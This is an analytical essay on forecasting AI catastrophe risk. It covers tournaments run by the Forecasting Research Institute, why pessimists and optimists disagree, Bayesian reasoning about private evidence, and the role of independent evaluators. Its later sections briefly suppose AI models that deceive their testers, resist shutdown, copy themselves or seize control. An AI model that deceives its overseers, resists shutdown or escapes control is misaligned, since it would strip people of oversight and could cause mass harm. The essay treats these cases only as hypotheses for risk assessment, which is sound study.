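The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of predicting events over short periods. The institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

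Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Participants had four months to share their best arguments and incentives to do so, but neither side changed the other's views much.

The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions later became known, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Four of these questions concerned AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

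| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. So the group that considered AI more dangerous was also more accurate about its progress.

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. All four came about because AI improved faster than most people expected, so, like the three art dealers who consulted the same expert, they may count for little more than one result, with a ratio of about 3. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65, but that treats the results as independent. The ratio is also evidence about who understood AI progress better, which is only part of what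 makes someone right about extinction.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology, where they expected too much progress. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. If experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, that habit would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen, even if they had no special insight into either.

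When the institute compared individuals, it found that those who had scored well on the 38 questions gave much the same estimates of long-term risk as those who had scored badly. But the questions also covered subjects such as carbon capture and nuclear weapons, so there could be a link between accuracy about AI and fear of AI that doesn't show up in these scores.

More recent forecasts fit the comparison between groups. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated its speed, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

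Some of the misses were very large. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026. He had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September.

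Forecasters have not always done so badly. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But the median for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low.

Company leaders can see unreleased models and know what their companies plan to build next, so their accuracy is some evidence that inside access helps people predict what AI will be able to do. It is weaker evidence for pessimism over optimism, because someone can expect AI to improve very quickly and also expect it to go well. A catastrophe would require not only capable AI, but also that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals itself, and that nobody stops it in time.

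The institute's expert panel gives a rough idea of how much the speed of AI progress matters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts. In May and June 2026, the survey behind *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

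Converted to odds, the second figure is about 5.4 times the first. If these experts are right, even someone who switched from being sure of slow progress to being sure of rapid progress should multiply the odds of catastrophe by only about 5. The odds that pessimists and optimists give can differ by a much larger factor.

### How much private evidence the gap would need

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to find out why. It published *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* in 2024. The eleven pessimists were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the eleven optimists were superforecasters and the other two were experts. Over eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued, online and in video calls.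 The median optimist spent 80 hours on the project and the median pessimist spent 31.

At the start, the median pessimist put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median optimist put it at 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants did not credit the project's arguments with changing their minds.

The pessimists' credence of 20% is odds of 0.25, and the optimists' 0.12% is odds of 0.0012, so the pessimists' odds were still about 208 times the optimists'. Suppose that a typical pessimist and a typical optimist started from the same credence, and that private evidence explains the whole gap. If their evidence was equally strong in opposite directions, each side's evidence needed a likelihood ratio of about 14, because 14.4 × 14.4 is about 208. Both must also have started at about 1.7%. From any other starting point,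 one side would have needed stronger evidence than the other.

| Credence both started from | Ratio the pessimist's evidence needs, for catastrophe | Ratio the optimist's evidence needs, against it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 208 |
| 5% | 4.8 | 44 |
| 1.7% | 14 | 14 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 4.2 |
| 0.12% | 208 | 1 |

A ratio of 14 is hard to reach. The art dealers' experts had ratios of 4, and a good informant had a ratio of 9. A pessimist's evidence reaches 14 only if she had at most a 7% chance of coming across it in a world where AI never causes a catastrophe. An alarming result in a laboratory test probably falls well short of this, since companies could easily get alarming results from early models and then fix the problem. An optimist's evidence has to be just as unlikely in a world heading for catastrophe, but an AI company could have spent 2023 testing well-behaved models and still build a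 disastrous one in 2060.

Confidential facts are not among the causes of disagreement that the institute found. Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, with the median optimist giving it a 90% chance and the median pessimist 88%. The institute defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The groups disagreed about when AI would far surpass humans in everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

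Differences like these can produce a very large gap without anyone having remarkable evidence. Suppose, as a simplification, that a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong. Someone who gives each a 67% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends up at 20%. Someone who gives each just under 19% ends up at 0.12%. A pessimist might object to this setup. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the pessimists' summary of their own position began with the claim that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right, and that the optimists' summary of the pessimists' position left this claim out.

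The institute also found more general differences in outlook. The optimists tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the pessimists thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The pessimists were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the optimists thought a poor guide to the future. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a similar difficulty in finding a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents become able to seize control from humanity. They think it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

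When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a major fall in population or very low well-being, the medians were 40% for the pessimists and 30% for the optimists, an odds ratio of only 1.6. Much of the dispute is apparently about timing. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median pessimist said 2045 and the median optimist said 2450. A confidential test result might give someone a reason to say 2045, but it is hard to imagine one that would support 2450.

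So these people seem to have disagreed mostly because the shared evidence struck them differently and they started from different comparisons. Both sides can claim private evidence of that kind. It also leaves them without an agreed figure to go back to, as happened to the art dealers who had only the sale records.

### When insiders disagree

People who have seen unreleased models disagree about the risk, judging by the employees who spoke to Mills. Some thought the control problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. So seeing the models doesn't seem to settle the question. When two people at the same company have seen the same tests and disagree, neither can cite that access as a reason to favor their own view over the other's.

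Access can still be informative. Suppose that two people join a laboratory, one with a credence of 1% in catastrophe and the other with 20%. Both then see an alarming test result with a likelihood ratio of 3. The first should go up to about 3% and the second to about 43%. The ratio between their odds hasn't changed, but both have learned something that an outsider hasn't. To find out whether access makes people more worried, one would have to ask new employees for their estimates before they saw any unreleased models and again a year later.

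Comparing insiders with outsiders is a poor substitute. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as putting the chance of disaster over the next few decades at 25%. The median expert on the institute's panel gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, though the expert and Amodei may not have the same outcome in mind. Amodei may have seen something frightening, but people who already worry about AI may also be more likely to work on its safety and to stay in the field long enough to be asked for an estimate.

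In other fields, access to private information can matter less than skill with public information. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, says that superforecasters were over 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. The company is advertising its own product, but if the claim is right, an insider cannot assume that secret information makes her the better judge. Superforecasters have, however, underestimated AI progress more than the experts have, so they cannot assume that a good record in geopolitics carries over to AI.

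Forecasters can also disagree without having different private evidence. The institute now asks four leading AI models for forecasts, and in September 2026 their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The odds differ by a factor of about 5, although none of the models has the kind of impressions that people form over years inside a laboratory and cannot pass on.

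### What a pessimist, an optimist and an outsider should conclude

Suppose a pessimist at 20% learns that an optimist has private evidence as strong as hers. She should return to the credence that the public evidence supports, and how far she moves depends on how much weight she gave her private evidence. If she gave it a likelihood ratio of 14, she should drop to 1.7%, but if she gave it a ratio of only 2, she should drop to 11%. If she relied entirely on published arguments, she has nothing to cancel and can stay at 20%, at least until she considers that an able person has read the same arguments and reached a different answer.

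The optimist at 0.12% has to make the same calculation in the other direction. A ratio of 14 against catastrophe takes him back up to 1.7%, and a ratio of 2 takes him to 0.24%. He has no reason to go to 50%, which would multiply his estimate by more than 400 merely because someone else had evidence he couldn't see.

This all assumes that the optimist has private evidence too. If a pessimist knows a confidential fact and the optimist has no comparable evidence, nothing cancels her fact, and he should give it some weight once he has good reason to believe her. But it may not change his estimate much. If he accepts a test result with a likelihood ratio of 3, his estimate should rise from 0.12% to 0.36%.

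If the two sides disagree only about how the shared evidence strikes them, the conciliatory view says they should meet somewhere in the middle, but there is more than one way to calculate the middle. Averaging 20% and 0.12% gives about 10%, while moving each side's odds toward the other's by the same factor, about 14, gives 1.7%. The average makes sense if each side is equally likely to be the one that read the evidence correctly, and the lower figure if their impressions are two equal and opposite pieces of evidence. Giving each other equal weight doesn't settle which figure to use, and the first is about six times the second.

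An outsider has neither side's private evidence, but she knows that people claim to have it. She should ask how much more likely she would be to hear such claims if a catastrophe were coming than if it were not. Some employees would probably be frightened in either case. She should not count each frightened employee as a new piece of evidence unless she knows how many of them formed their fears independently.

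She could start from forecasts that rest mostly on public information. The median expert on the institute's panel gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the four AI models give 12.3%. The best models now forecast about as accurately as superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But these models learned from texts by pessimists and optimists, so their estimates provide little independent check on either side.

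She should also check what each figure measures. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts who gave a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. The panel's experts gave a 0.3% chance by 2030 of a much larger catastrophe, one that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

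None of these people can tell from a credence alone which precautions are worth taking. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and some safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk. Even at the optimists' 0.12%, the measure would save nearly a million lives on average. It might still be a bad idea if it were unlikely to work, or if it delayed medicines that would save more people. But an optimist can support precautions without becoming a pessimist, and the institute notes that many of the optimists in its project found their own estimates worryingly high.

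The two sides may also agree about smaller disasters. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers can do this without deciding whose intuitions about AI are right.

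### What outside evaluators can settle

Outside evaluators can help most when the private evidence is a confidential fact. Suppose an employee says that an unreleased model deceived the people testing it. If an outsider thinks there is only a 75% chance that the story has reached her correctly, a likelihood ratio of 4 falls to 1.9 for her, as it did for the art dealers on their worst usable telephone line. Suppose the company then lets an independent evaluator examine the records, repeat the tests and publish the findings. If the evaluator is trustworthy, people no longer have to rely on the employee's word, and the likelihood ratio is close to 4 for everyone, pessimist or optimist.

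The same procedure works for reassuring results. It works best if the evaluator chooses the tests and commits beforehand to publishing the outcome, because a company that chose which results to release could publish only the reassuring ones. The evaluator can withhold details that would help an attacker, as long as it discloses enough for people to judge how serious the finding is.

Participants in the 2023 project looked for questions whose answers could narrow their disagreement by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, or a similar group would conclude that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute found that the optimists, who were unimpressed by theoretical arguments, would take a real demonstration of these capabilities seriously, and that the pessimists would worry less if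 years went by without one.

Yet the institute expected the answer to close only 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair, or about 5% of the gap. That is an average over the possible answers, so a clearly alarming finding could close more of it. The two sides were mostly unsure about different things. The questions that mattered most to the pessimists were about whether researchers would learn to align AI, while the optimists cared more about lethal technologies and whether AI systems would be seen seeking power. A finding that resolves one side's doubts may therefore do little to resolve the other's. Even with the same facts, the two sides may draw different lessons, as LeCun and an OpenAI safety researcher did from poor security at AI laboratories.

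Intuitions are even harder to check, because there are no records to inspect. An evaluator could confirm that a model resisted shutdown in 12 of 100 trials, but not that Yudkowsky has understood something about intelligence that Ngo has missed. The closest substitute would be to have both men predict the results of the evaluator's next fifty tests. If one did clearly better, that would be a reason to trust his intuitions about similar models.

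It is less clear how far they should trust him about much more capable AI, since neither man would have had any feedback on that. Most of the 2023 project's questions resolve in 2030, and the institute leaves open how much weight to give the more accurate side's estimates for 2100 after that.
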